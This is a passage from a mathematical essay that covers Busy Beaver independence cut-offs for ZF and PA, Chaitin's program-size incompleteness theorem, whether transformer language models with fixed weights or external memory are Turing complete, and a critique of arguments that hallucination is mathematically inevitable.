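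BusyBeaverWiki listed no smaller machine for ZF at the end of October 2026, so the cut-off for ZF was then known to lie between 6 and 215. The lower figure comes from the proof of BB(5), which was written in Rocq. Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF, so a Rocq proof does not automatically yield a proof in ZF, but the wiki's editors note that this proof uses only techniques that ZF can reproduce.

### Why the axiom of choice makes no difference

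The machines of O'Rear, Riebel and Wade search for a contradiction in a theory even smaller than ZF. It omits the axiom of regularity, which among other things forbids a set from being a member of itself. The machines still work equally well for ZFC, and Matthew House explains why in his exchange with Ligocki by translating proofs from one theory to the other.

Gödel's constructible universe, L, is a collection of sets, definable in ZF, that is built in stages by explicit definitions. Restricting every "for all sets" and "there is a set" in a statement to members of L translates it into a statement about L. ZF proves the translation of every axiom of ZFC, including the axiom of choice. If ZFC contained a contradiction, translating its proof line by line would produce a contradiction in ZF. A similar translation, using a different collection of sets, turns a contradiction in ZF into one in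 ZF without regularity. So either all three theories are consistent or none is, and one machine gives an upper bound on the cut-off for each.

The cut-offs of ZF and ZFC are equal. BusyBeaverWiki derives this from a theorem of Joseph Shoenfield, which implies that ZF proves every non-halting statement that ZFC proves. For Busy Beaver values, the translation is enough without that theorem. L contains the same whole numbers as the full universe of sets, so restricting a statement such as "BB(n) = k" to L does not change its meaning. The translation therefore turns any ZFC proof of the statement into a ZF proof.

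### Machines for weaker and stronger theories

House also modified Wade's 432-state machine to build machines for two other theories. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records both under his username for February 2026. For PA, he replaced the axioms of set theory with a single schema that allows adding a member to a set and selecting the members of a set that satisfy a formula, which is enough to reconstruct PA. This machine has 372 states. For ZFC with the axiom that there are arbitrarily large subtle cardinals, a type of large cardinal, he added the axiom of choice and a statement that Friedman had proved equivalent to the cardinal axiom. That machine has 493 states.

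So the machine for PA needed 60 fewer states and the one for the large cardinal axiom needed 61 more, although the theories differ enormously in strength. The number of states depends mostly on how concisely someone can write the axioms and the rules of logic. A theory can become much stronger without needing a much larger machine, so we can't assume that new axioms move the cut-off far.

A machine for a strong theory also gives a bound for weaker ones. If PA proved that the 215-state machine never halts, it would prove that ZF is consistent. PA can prove that if ZF is consistent, then so is PA, so it would prove its own consistency. The 215-state machine therefore gives a bound for PA too. That bound was better than the one from the machine House built for PA, presumably because more effort had gone into shrinking the 215-state machine.

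PA's bound fell again on 16 November 2026, when a user called svennik-alt-account found a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations (NF) is inconsistent. Willard Van Orman Quine proposed NF in 1937 as an alternative to the usual set theories. According to the announcement that theHigherGeometer quotes, the discoverer used ChatGPT 6 Astra to find the machine. Astra also came up with the informal idea for a new result about NF, which Claude Fable 5.2 turned into a Lean proof. The proof shows that one can reconstruct NF inside a better-understood variant, which allows objects that are not sets and has an axiom of infinity. This Lean proof does not cover the machine's transition table.

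NF contains ordinary arithmetic, so a contradiction in PA would give one in NF, and PA can prove this. If PA proved that the 192-state machine never halts, it would again prove its own consistency. So if the machine is correct, PA proves no value of BB for 192 or more states.

The same argument does not work for ZF, because ZF can prove that NF is consistent. That question had been open for decades when Randall Holmes found a proof. Wilshaw (2024), in *New Foundations is consistent*, gives a version that uses the axioms of ZFC and that Wilshaw checked in Lean. Holmes (2026), in *Some context for the recent proof*, describes the completed proof as their joint work. ZFC therefore proves that the 192-state machine runs forever, and so does ZF, because ZF proves every non-halting statement that ZFC proves. A machine bounds the cut-off of ZF only if ZF cannot prove that the machine never halts,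 so the bound for ZF remained 215.

### How low the cut-off might be

In his 2020 survey, Aaronson conjectured that ZF does not prove the value of BB(20) and that PA does not prove the value of BB(10), which would put the cut-offs at no more than 20 for ZF and 10 for PA. He gave two reasons for the ZF conjecture. First, a few people working sporadically had already reduced the machine from more than a million states to fewer than a thousand, so he saw no reason to think they were near the limit. Second, machines with only five or six states already lead to problems resembling the Collatz conjecture, which is still open. It says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. He chose a lower number for PA because mathematicians know several fairly elementary statements that PA cannot prove.

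The first reason looks stronger after October 2026, since the machine shrank from 748 states to 215 in the six years after Aaronson wrote. But each contradiction-searching machine still has to encode a system of logic, and a 20-state machine has a table of only forty entries. Reaching 20 states may well require a statement that ZF cannot prove for some other reason, perhaps a statement closer in spirit to Friedman's. The second reason is weaker because a hard problem need not be independent of ZF. The five-state champion also carries out a Collatz-like process, and the value of BB(5) turned out to be provable. BB(6) is still unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki, finding it would require settling a Collatz-like problem, but nobody has shown that ZF cannot settle that problem.

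In 2025, after new lower bounds showed how vast BB(6) is, Aaronson said that perhaps he should lower his guess for ZFC to 7, 8 or 9. A commenter asked why a larger BB(6) should affect the guess. "Truthfully I have no idea", Aaronson replied, though he still felt he should adjust downwards. Another commenter, Joshua Zelinsky, offered a partial reason. He said that some statements are independent of a theory because they involve functions that grow too fast for the theory to handle, and that the new bounds show very small machines can behave in very complicated ways.

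Nobody has proved that ZF's cut-off is higher than 6. Raising that lower bound means determining more values of BB. Aaronson thinks that showing ZF settles BB(20) would be "astronomically harder" than resolving P versus NP, the best-known open problem about the speed of computation.

### Why BB(215) is still a definite number

Busy Beaver numbers beyond the cut-off have definite values, even though the theory can't prove what they are. BB(215) is the length of the longest halting run among finitely many machines (861<sup>430</sup>), whether or not ZF can prove its value. We call this length b.

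ZF can refute every candidate k for BB(215) other than b. If k is smaller than b, running the champion past step k shows that BB(215) is larger than k. If k is larger than b, running all the 215-state machines for k steps shows that none of them halts on exactly step k, as one would have to if BB(215) were k. Both calculations are finite, so ZF can reproduce them. The true value is therefore the only explicit number that ZF cannot refute, but nobody can find it by elimination because there are infinitely many other numbers to eliminate.

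The continuum hypothesis is different because ZFC, if consistent, is compatible with several conflicting answers to how many real numbers there are, and no finite calculation can refute any of them. For BB(215), a theory can consistently deny the true value, b, only if it doesn't give another. Adding the axiom "BB(215) is not b" to ZF produces a theory that proves BB(215) is some whole number, but also proves, for each particular whole number, that BB(215) is not that number. The theory has no contradiction, but it lacks the ω-consistency that Gödel assumed in his original proof.

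Aaronson asks anyone who doubts that BB(1000) has a definite value to say where the doubt begins. BB(2) is 6 and BB(3) is 21, as surely as 5 + 5 is 10, and the definition stays the same as the number of states increases. Someone who thinks non-halting statements have no definite truth value beyond what ZF proves could not say that the doubt begins at the cut-off where ZF stops proving values, because ZF cannot prove that it has a cut-off. The claim that ZF has no proof of any value for BB(215) is itself a non-halting statement, since it means that a search through all of ZF's proofs would never find one.

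## How a program's size limits what it can establish

The cut-off for ZF depends on what ZF's axioms can prove. Counting bits gives a cruder limit on how far along the Busy Beaver sequence a program of a given length can get. This limit applies to every program, whatever axioms it uses, if any.

### The length of the shortest program

The program-size complexity of a string of bits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. Many writers call this Kolmogorov complexity, usually written K(s) for a string s. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, gives the example of 000101 repeated a million times. That string is six million bits long, but a very short program prints it.

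Most strings have no such pattern. There are fewer than 2<sup>n−10</sup> programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. For the rest, no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string.

The exact value of K(s) depends slightly on the programming language. Anyone can write an interpreter for one language in another, so switching languages changes every complexity by at most the length of an interpreter. Andrey Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) quotes his conclusion that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is, for practical purposes, a definite number.

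To show that a string s has low complexity K(s), it is enough to give a short program that prints it. Showing that K(s) > n is harder, because one must rule out every program of n bits or fewer, including those that are still running. "K(s) > n" is therefore a non-halting statement, meaning that a search that runs all those programs in parallel will never find one that prints s and stops.

### Chaitin's theorem

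A theory also has a size, the length of the shortest program that lists its theorems. Chaitin proved that a sound theory cannot prove that a string's complexity is much greater than the theory's own size. More exactly, for some constant c that is the same for every theory, a sound theory T of size k proves no statement "K(s) > n" with n ≥ k + c. The proof constructs a program S.

1. S contains the k-bit program that lists T's theorems, plus some fixed instructions. Let c be the length of these instructions, so that S has k + c bits in all.
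2. The instructions tell S to measure the k-bit part, add c, and go through T's theorems until it reaches one of the form "K(s) > n" with n at least k + c. S then prints s and stops.
3. Suppose S finds such a theorem. Since T is sound, no program of k + c bits prints s. But S has k + c bits and prints s.
4. This is a contradiction, so S searches forever and T has no such theorem.

Chaitin compares this to a paradox that Bertrand Russell published and credited to G. G. Berry. The phrase "the smallest number that no phrase of under a hundred characters can define" has 75 characters, yet it seems to define that number. The program S avoids the paradox because its search never succeeds.

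*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) roughly estimates that the limit is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and language. A string recording 200,000 coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000 bits, but neither PA nor ZF can prove this about that string or any other.

This differs from Gödel's and Rosser's theorems, where a program can compute a specific unprovable statement from the theory's axioms. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that a program can compute a suitable limit from any given theory, but that no program can produce, for every theory, a string whose complexity exceeds that limit. Almost every long string is complex enough, so coin tosses will produce one with overwhelming probability, though not with certainty.

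### The Busy Beaver form

For programs measured in bits, let the Busy Beaver function B(m) be the most steps that any halting program of at most m bits takes. There is a constant c such that no n-bit program can print an upper bound on B(m) if m is n + c or more.

Suppose an n-bit program prints a number N and halts. If we add c bits of instructions that make it count up to N before halting, the new program has n + c bits and runs for more than N steps. So B(m) > N whenever m ≥ n + c.

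This argument applies whether a program derives its number from axioms, follows a rule of thumb, or has the number written into it, so it doesn't depend on proof. A lucky guess can't get around the limit, because a program containing the lucky number would have to be too long.

The same limit applies to theories. If a sound theory of size k proved an upper bound on B(m) for some m much greater than k, a program only slightly longer than k bits could search for that proof and print the bound. Lafitte (2009), in *Busy beavers gone wild*, shows that the theory need only be consistent for the limit to hold. Past some point, a consistent theory proves no upper bound on the Busy Beaver function, true or false, and the theory can itself prove that its consistency implies this.

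*The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) gives a version in terms of Turing machine states. Let Σ(n) be the older form of BB(n), which counts the 1s left on the tape instead of the steps. For each standard theory T, there is a number of states n(T) such that T cannot prove that any specific whole number is greater than Σ(n(T)), even though all but finitely many are.

### How few bits would be enough

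The limit is nearly exact, because a program of about n bits can determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Chaitin points out that it is enough to know how many of them halt. For the 2,097,151 programs of at most 20 bits, that number fits in 21 bits, whereas a table of answers would need one bit per program. One runs all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest will never halt.

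Chaitin later found a single number that does this for programs of every length. It requires a language in which no program is the beginning of a longer one, so that a computer reading a program bit by bit can tell where it ends. Suppose a coin toss decides each bit as the computer asks for it. The halting probability, Ω, is the probability that this produces a program that halts. A particular program of length |p| comes up with probability 2<sup>−|p|</sup>, so

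Ω = the sum of 2<sup>−|p|</sup> over all programs p that halt.

The value of Ω depends on the language, but in any such language its first n binary digits determine which programs of at most n bits halt. Aaronson gives the proof.

1. Let Ω<sub>n</sub> be the number formed by the first n digits. It is less than Ω, but by less than 2<sup>−n</sup>.
2. Run all programs in parallel, and keep a running total. Whenever a program p halts, add 2<sup>−|p|</sup> to the total.
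3. The total approaches Ω from below, so at some point it reaches Ω<sub>n</sub>.
4. If a program of at most n bits is still running at that point, it will never halt. If it did, it would add at least 2<sup>−n</sup> and take the total above Ω.

A program that contains these n digits and the instructions for using them is only slightly longer than n bits. So for every n, some program of about n bits correctly answers the halting question for all programs up to n bits long. Even if somebody had this program, it would be useless in practice, because it has to run until the slowest halting program of n bits finishes, which takes B(n) steps.

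Nobody has a way to find these programs, because a method that produced the digits of Ω for every n would solve the halting problem. Checking a candidate is no easier. In the lecture *From Philosophy to Program Size*, Chaitin states that a theory of size k can determine at most k + c digits of Ω, even if scattered through the expansion. For a dialect of Lisp, he calculated that c is 15,328 bits.

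Running a candidate program gives only partial evidence about its digits. If the digits form too large a number, the total never reaches it and the program runs forever, which looks the same as a correct program that needs more time. If the number is too small, the program stops waiting too soon and may wrongly report that another program never halts. Running that other program until it halts is the only way to discover the error.

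*Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability* (Raatikainen, 2000) shows that Chaitin's result about Ω is not the strongest possible version of Gödel's theorem, although Chaitin has sometimes described it that way. A device that answered halting questions could compute every digit of Ω, but it could not determine, for every program, whether the program halts on infinitely many inputs. Similarly, PA with every true non-halting statement added as an axiom would determine every digit of Ω, but it would still not prove a theorem about finite combinatorics that Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed to be unprovable in PA.

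### The dispute over what the theorem means

Chaitin also proposed measuring the power of a set of axioms in bits, and drew the broader conclusion from his 1974 results that axioms with fewer than t bits of information cannot yield theorems that contain t bits. As he later put it, nobody can derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. Logicians including Michiel van Lambalgen, Panu Raatikainen and Torkel Franzén have objected to this interpretation, though none of them disputes the theorem itself.

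The claim about weight is false if taken literally. PA proves N + 1 = 1 + N for every whole number N, and for most very large N this theorem, as a string of symbols, is far more complex than PA. Salehi recounts in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) that Chaitin acknowledged this example in 1992. Chaitin then retreated to the claim that a theory cannot prove that a specific object is much more complex than the theory, which Salehi notes is a restatement of the incompleteness theorem.

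Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, traces the error to a confusion between using a word and mentioning it. We use the word "Boston" when we give the city's population, and we mention it when we say that it has six letters. The metaphor confuses the two by comparing the complexity of the axioms as text with the complexity of something else, as stated in a theorem.

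Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen claimed in 2005 that the principle holds if one measures information as a sentence's complexity minus its length. Salehi refutes this with sentences of the form "if 0 = 1, then S", which every theory proves, whatever S is. Such a sentence is only a few symbols longer than S and about as complex, so its value on the proposed measure is close to that of S, which can be as high as one likes. Some measures do satisfy the principle, but the ones Salehi begins with are of little use, including one that gives every theory the same value.

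The limit in Chaitin's theorem does not reliably reflect how strong a theory is. Van Lambalgen showed in 1989 that infinitely many theories, each stronger than the last, share the same limit. Raatikainen adds that a weaker theory can have more complex axioms than a stronger one. Primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory of whole numbers, appears to have more complex axioms than ZFC. An enormous list of equations like 5 = 5 may also be very complex, although the whole list follows from the single axiom that everything equals itself. The small difference in size between House's machines for PA and for a large cardinal theory also suggests that size is a poor measure of strength.

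Raatikainen's most striking objection concerns coding, the way programs correspond to numbers. For any theory, he constructs a coding in which the limit is zero. He also constructs codings in which it is as large as one likes, by giving short codes to many programs whose behaviour is trivial to establish. He attributes the limit to the first program in the coding that runs forever without the theory being able to prove that it does. The limit can be higher than that program's code, because a theory may be unable to prove that a program runs forever and yet prove that it could only ever print one particular string. But it cannot be lower, so it depends partly on the code of a single program, which is a poor measure of a theory's strength.

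Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff accept these constructions but reject the conclusion, because the codings are very unnatural and a similar trick could make the complexity of *War and Peace* zero without making the concept of complexity useless. This is a fair answer to the argument from coding, but it does not address the other examples, which compare familiar theories and need no strange coding. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff also cite Calude and Jürgensen's paper, whose central theorem Salehi has since refuted.

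Porter (2021) offers a more recent defence in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, but claims only that more complex theories can, in general, prove more. Porter concedes that this is much weaker than Chaitin's principle.

In 2001 the mathematician Joseph Shipman suggested on a logicians' mailing list that a theory's information content gives an upper bound on its strength. Raatikainen replied that something like this might hold, but worried that talk of upper bounds would lead people to expect a correlation between the two. For a language model, the counting argument gives only an upper bound. The size of the weights can show that the model cannot establish some results, but not that it can establish any others.

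### The limit for a trillion weights

A model with a trillion 8-bit weights has 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits of weights. The code that runs the model is so much shorter that we can ignore it, along with the constants in the theorems above.

To compare this with the Busy Beaver numbers, we need to convert bits into states. Aaronson shows that describing an n-state machine takes n log<sub>2</sub> n bits plus a smaller term proportional to n, if machines that differ only in the names of their states count as the same. He also notes that the shortest program that prints BB(n) has about this length. The size limit is therefore near the value of n for which

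n log<sub>2</sub> n = 8 × 10<sup>12</sup>.

The solution is about 2.1 × 10<sup>11</sup>, since its base-2 logarithm is a little under 38. Including the smaller term lowers it to about 1.9 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Either way, a program of this size cannot print a correct upper bound on BB(n) if n is much more than 200 billion.

If ZF is consistent, a model that asserted only ZF's theorems would reach its limit by 215 states, while the limit set by its size would be about a billion times higher. Even a model with a million 8-bit weights would have a size limit of several hundred thousand states. Size would be the lower limit only if the whole program fit into a few thousand bits, less than a page of text. So a model's axioms and methods will limit it long before the number of its weights does.

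A model also can't be expected to use the room between 215 and 200 billion states. To get near the size limit, a program needs bits that carry as much information about halting as the digits of Ω do. A model's weights are computed from the training code, the training data and some random seeds, none of which supplies such bits. The weights' complexity can be no greater than the combined length of those inputs, and it may be far less than 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits.

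High complexity also does not imply knowledge of halting. A string of 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> coin tosses is almost certainly about as complex as the same number of digits of Ω, but only the digits of Ω would help determine which programs halt. The chance that the coin tosses match even the first thirty digits of Ω is less than one in a billion. Random seeds can therefore make the weights more complex without helping the model prove anything.

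Much of what the weights store concerns vocabulary, grammar, history, programming and so on, and most of the training data is not about halting. The data does include mathematics, including the axioms that mathematicians use, but these axioms take up very little space. The full table of the 215-state machine, with all the axioms and rules of logic it needs, fits into about 4,200 bits.

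## Whether a language model with fixed weights is such a program

The theorems concern finite programs that have unlimited memory, receive no further input and list only true statements. A language model with fixed weights has limited working memory, and some of what it writes is false. The limited memory makes it weaker than a Turing machine, at least until it has a place to store text. The false statements violate premise 2, and without that premise the argument does not show that the model must miss any true statement.

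### How a model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how such a network generates text. The text is first cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and then a loop begins.

1. The network turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects both the token and its position.
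2. A fixed number of layers recalculate these lists. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and the weights determine which tokens count and how much.
3. From the last token's list, the network calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
4. A selection rule picks one token and appends it to the text, and the loop starts again.

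The loop doesn't change the weights. The first three steps are ordinary arithmetic, so the same text always gives the same probabilities. Only step 4 can be random, since many systems draw a token at random according to its probability. These random draws amount to an extra input. The simplest system avoids them by always picking the most likely token, which makes the whole loop deterministic.

A program can carry out this loop because the model has finitely many weights, each with finitely many digits. A weight with infinitely many digits could in principle contain all of Ω, and then no program could imitate the model. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that researchers widely regard unlimited precision as unrealistic.

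### A model with nothing but its window

The context window is the largest number of tokens that the network can take in at once. Suppose that the vocabulary has 10<sup>5</sup> tokens and the window holds 10<sup>6</sup>. The number of different full windows is then

(10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> = 10<sup>5,000,000</sup>.

Once the text is longer than the window, the oldest tokens drop out of it. If the selection rule is deterministic, the current window determines the next token and so the next window. If the same window occurs twice, the model will therefore repeat the tokens it generated between the two occurrences forever. The run must stop or start repeating within about 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> steps.

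*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) describes any deterministic language model with a bounded context as equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible configurations and no tape. The halting problem is solvable in principle for such a machine, because if it is still running after as many steps as it has configurations, it will never stop.

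A model of this kind can also produce only finitely many statements. Only finitely many prompts fit in the window, and each leads to a run that stops or repeats, so each run completes finitely many different statements. The model could not list every correct sum of two whole numbers, although PA proves all of them. Its limit is therefore much stricter than Gödel's, and it results only from a shortage of memory.

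No model will ever run through all 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> possible windows. A laptop is also a finite automaton by the same reasoning, and we still call it a general-purpose computer because we can always add storage. But a model's window is small compared with a laptop's memory. A million tokens hold about 17 million bits, or two megabytes, and a long calculation can need more than that. *Position* (2026) points out that deployed models depend on context management, a way of choosing what goes into the window, to handle text of arbitrary length.

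### Adding unlimited memory

A system is Turing complete if it can carry out every computation that a Turing machine can. A transformer cannot change a token it has written, so its text cannot serve directly as a tape, but it can serve as a log in which each token records the new state, the symbol written and the movement of the head. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline how the network recovers the symbol now under the head.

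1. It adds up the head movements in the log to find the current cell.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was on that cell.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

The two-state machine that halts after six steps started on cell 3, and its first five moves were right, left, left, left and right, so it is now on cell 2. It was last there at step 4, when it wrote a 1. It therefore reads a 1 in state B and halts.

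Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that transformers can simulate Turing machines in this way if the numbers inside the network have unlimited precision. With fixed precision, the network has only finitely many position labels for an unlimited number of positions. The paper shows that the network then responds only to the proportions in which the labelled symbols occur, and is no longer Turing complete.

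The construction in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) requires far less precision. It lets a transformer simulate t steps of a Turing machine by generating t tokens of intermediate text, and the number of digits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The proof assumes that attention goes entirely to the highest-scoring tokens, whereas real models spread it over all of them. It also assumes that a token cannot attend to itself and that a layer can normalize a selected part of its input.

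Without the intermediate text, the model runs the same number of layers however hard the question is. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, it then cannot even determine in general whether one point in a graph of one-way links can be reached from another.

More recent constructions resemble real models more closely. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Brösamle and Eckstein use the standard form of attention and low precision. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format would be precise enough for contexts of up to about 10<sup>38</sup> tokens, although a longer calculation needs a larger network. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the network the same size and enlarges only the context window, in proportion to the memory the calculation needs.

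These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them or that any existing model has them. *Position* adds that enlarging a model for longer inputs produces a family of models, one for each length, rather than a single universal one. This objection is decisive for a model whose weights, precision and window are all fixed. By the counting argument, such a model cannot be Turing complete unless it has memory elsewhere.

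### Existing models as general-purpose computers

Schuurmans showed that adding external memory makes an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, computationally universal. The memory was a dictionary of named entries. A short program fetched a prompt from the dictionary, gave it to the model, and stored any values the model's reply assigned. A finite automaton could do the program's text processing, so that processing could not have been the source of the system's universality.

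The prompts described a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, which can imitate every other Turing machine. Only 29 cases could arise, because the machine has 30 combinations of state and symbol, and one state does the same thing for both symbols. Schuurmans ran all 29 with deterministic selection, and the model answered each correctly. This finite check proves that the system would simulate the machine correctly for any number of steps. The result took some effort, since not every model Schuurmans tried could do it, and Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow "if, then, else" instructions.

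In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) replaced the dictionary with one long string of symbols. At each step, the model reads the two symbols at the front, its reply is added to the end, and the front moves forward by one symbol, so the string works like a loop of tape. Imitating the same universal machine takes 2,027 rules, and with a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all of them correctly. Of these rules, 2,011 add one symbol and 16 add two. Without those 16, the string could never grow and the system would not be Turing complete.

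The method is slow. If the string has 1,000 symbols, moving the simulated head one cell to the right takes nearly a billion calls to the model.

The string is another external memory with a simpler way of reading and writing, although Schuurmans and colleagues present this as universality without outside help. The string can be much longer than the context window, so something other than the network has to store it. The system also has to put each new token at the far end of the string, whereas a model normally adds it directly after the text in its window.

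| Work | Weights | What has to grow with the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | chosen for the proof | text in view; precision |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | chosen for the proof | text in view; precision, logarithmically |
| *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* | chosen for the proof | text in view |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | chosen for the proof | text in view; depth and width, logarithmically; precision, even more slowly |
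| Schuurmans | existing model | external dictionary |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | existing model | external string |

A model with fixed weights and unlimited external memory can therefore be as powerful as a Turing machine, but no more powerful, because an ordinary program can simulate the network, the selection rule and the memory. If selection is deterministic and the model receives no input after the prompt, it satisfies premise 1.

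### The prompt is part of the program

A Turing-complete model can behave like any program, depending on its prompt. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single finite transformer can compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each. So the program P in the theorems corresponds to the weights and the prompt together, and changing the prompt can change which statement P fails to prove.

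Suppose a prompt contains the axioms of some theory and instructions to search through all possible proofs. Given enough memory and time, a model with fixed weights that follows the instructions exactly will find every theorem of that theory.

- For every prompt that leads the model to list only true statements, there is a true arithmetic statement that the model will never list.
- For every true arithmetic statement, there is a prompt that leads the model to a proof of it from axioms in the prompt.

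The second claim is easy to prove, because the prompt can include the statement itself as an axiom. A less trivial example is the statement that the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF runs forever. ZF cannot prove this if it is consistent. A prompt that supplies ZFC and the axiom about subtle cardinals would lead the model to a proof, because that stronger theory proves that ZF is consistent.

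The weights therefore do not put any particular true statement out of reach. But the model can prove a statement from axioms in the prompt without judging whether those axioms should be believed, so the proof is little evidence of what the model knows. Another prompt could supply ZF and the axiom that the 215-state machine halts. If ZF is consistent, this axiom is false but does not contradict ZF, and the model would derive its consequences in the same way.

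A prompt hardly affects the limit set by program size, which stays at about 200 billion states. Even a prompt that fills a million-token window has only about 17 million bits, compared with 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits for a trillion 8-bit weights.

### Why a model's output is not a theory

People normally ask a language model questions rather than have it follow a proof search exactly. The model answers from what it learned in training, sometimes wrongly, and may call the same statement true in one conversation and false in another.

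It is a mistake to treat everything a model would assert as a theory and apply Gödel's incompleteness theorem to it. A theory with one contradiction proves every statement, but a model that contradicts itself about one question does not go on to assert that 0 = 1, so its output is neither a consistent theory nor one that proves everything. Zhang avoids this mistake by stating the theorem only for an AI that proves its claims from a consistent set of axioms.

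*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) is less careful. It treats language models as finite systems of rewriting rules and argues that each such system fails to produce some truth about its own limits. The argument covers only "coherent" systems, which never derive both a statement and its negation, so it doesn't apply to a model that makes ordinary mistakes. Buono also claims that a program can decide what any such system derives by listing all the derivations, but going through the list can never show that a statement is not derivable.

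The theorems limit which statements a reader can accept based on a method that never errs. Because a model can be wrong, they do not limit which true statements it can print. A model might well write that the 215-state machine never halts, and it would be right if ZF is consistent.

### A proof checker sets the ceiling

One such method is to pass everything the model writes through a proof checker and keep only the statements whose proofs the checker accepts. If the checker works correctly, every accepted statement is a theorem of the theory it implements. If that theory is sound, every accepted statement is also true, which restores premise 2. The model and checker together must then leave some arithmetic statements unsettled.

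The checker's axioms limit what this combined system can prove. If the checker implements ZF, and ZF is consistent, no model can produce a proof of the value of BB(215) that the checker will accept, whatever the model's weights, prompt or method of selecting tokens. Zhang writes, "Searching faster cannot find a proof that does not exist under those rules." The prompt no longer determines the axioms, since the checker rejects any proof that relies on an assumption it does not have. People can raise the limit by adding an axiom to the checker, but they then need a reason to trust that axiom.

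With unlimited memory and time, the weights do not lower this limit. A model whose prompt makes it search through all possible proofs will eventually find every one that the checker would accept, so a brilliant model and a very poor one may be able to prove exactly the same theorems.

A good model can find proofs far faster than exhaustive search. With a vocabulary of 10<sup>5</sup> tokens, a 1,000-token proof is one of 10<sup>5,000</sup> strings of that length. No computer could find it by trying them all, but a good model might write it in a minute. In practice, the theorems a model proves depend almost entirely on its weights, even though the weights do not affect the theoretical limit.

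### Theorems that hallucination is inevitable

Some papers apply computability theory to a model's answers without any checker. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination, meaning any incorrect output, is mathematically inevitable. Their first argument numbers a list of models and a list of questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number says. The table shows this for three models.

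| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | no |
| "Correct" answer | no | no | yes |

Every model gets at least one answer wrong because the correct answers are defined to ensure it. The definition does not connect those answers to arithmetic or any other subject that people ask about. A program outside the list gives all the "correct" answers, so the theorem does not identify a set of questions on which every model must fail.

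The proof also wrongly assumes that a program can list all computable models. If one could, the "correct" answers would be computable, so some model on the list would give them. That model's answer to one question would then have to differ from itself, which is a contradiction. The argument works for narrower classes that still cover real models, such as programs that always finish within a set time limit.

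A second theorem is that the correct answers can be chosen so that each model is wrong infinitely often. The printed proof is faulty because it pairs question k with model number k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it contradicts each model only once. The theorem is still true, because one can instead pair the questions with models in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on, which returns to every model infinitely often.

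Even so, "infinitely many" errors may be a tiny proportion of all answers. With this order, the argument guarantees that model 0 gets about 1,400 of the first million questions wrong, or 0.14%. Among the first trillion, it guarantees about 1.4 million errors, or 0.00014%, and the guaranteed proportion keeps falling towards zero. A model may make many more mistakes than that, but the theorem does not show that it does, so Mohsin and colleagues are wrong to conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

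The third theorem has a sound proof and is about a real question, the halting problem, whose correct answers don't depend on the models. A program that answers "halts" or "never halts" for every program and input must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it made only finitely many errors, a table could correct them, and the corrected program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

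The theorem assumes, however, that the model always gives one of the two answers. A model that may also say "unknown" can avoid all errors, for example by running the given program for a million steps and answering "halts" only if it stops by then. Searching for proofs that programs run forever would let the model answer more questions, but it would still answer "unknown" to infinitely many.

Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge this option but present it as one side of a dilemma, which they credit to a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues. The model either refuses to answer and reveals its incompleteness, or answers and hallucinates. But someone who wants to know whether a program halts is much worse off with a confident wrong answer than with "unknown". The halting problem makes it impossible to answer every such question correctly, but it doesn't determine which kind of failure to accept.

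Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a second language model cannot remove all the errors of the first, because the same theorem applies to it. This argument does not apply to a proof checker, which only has to check whether a given proof follows the rules, not whether the statement is true.

The paper also argues from program size that most possible tables of answers are too complex for any program as short as the model to reproduce. This limits how many unrelated facts, such as dates, the weights can hold. Abstaining again avoids the errors, but a model could also look the facts up in documents. Mohsin and colleagues propose this remedy, which they call "bounded-oracle retrieval".

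## Inputs that a program could have produced: tools, documents and other models

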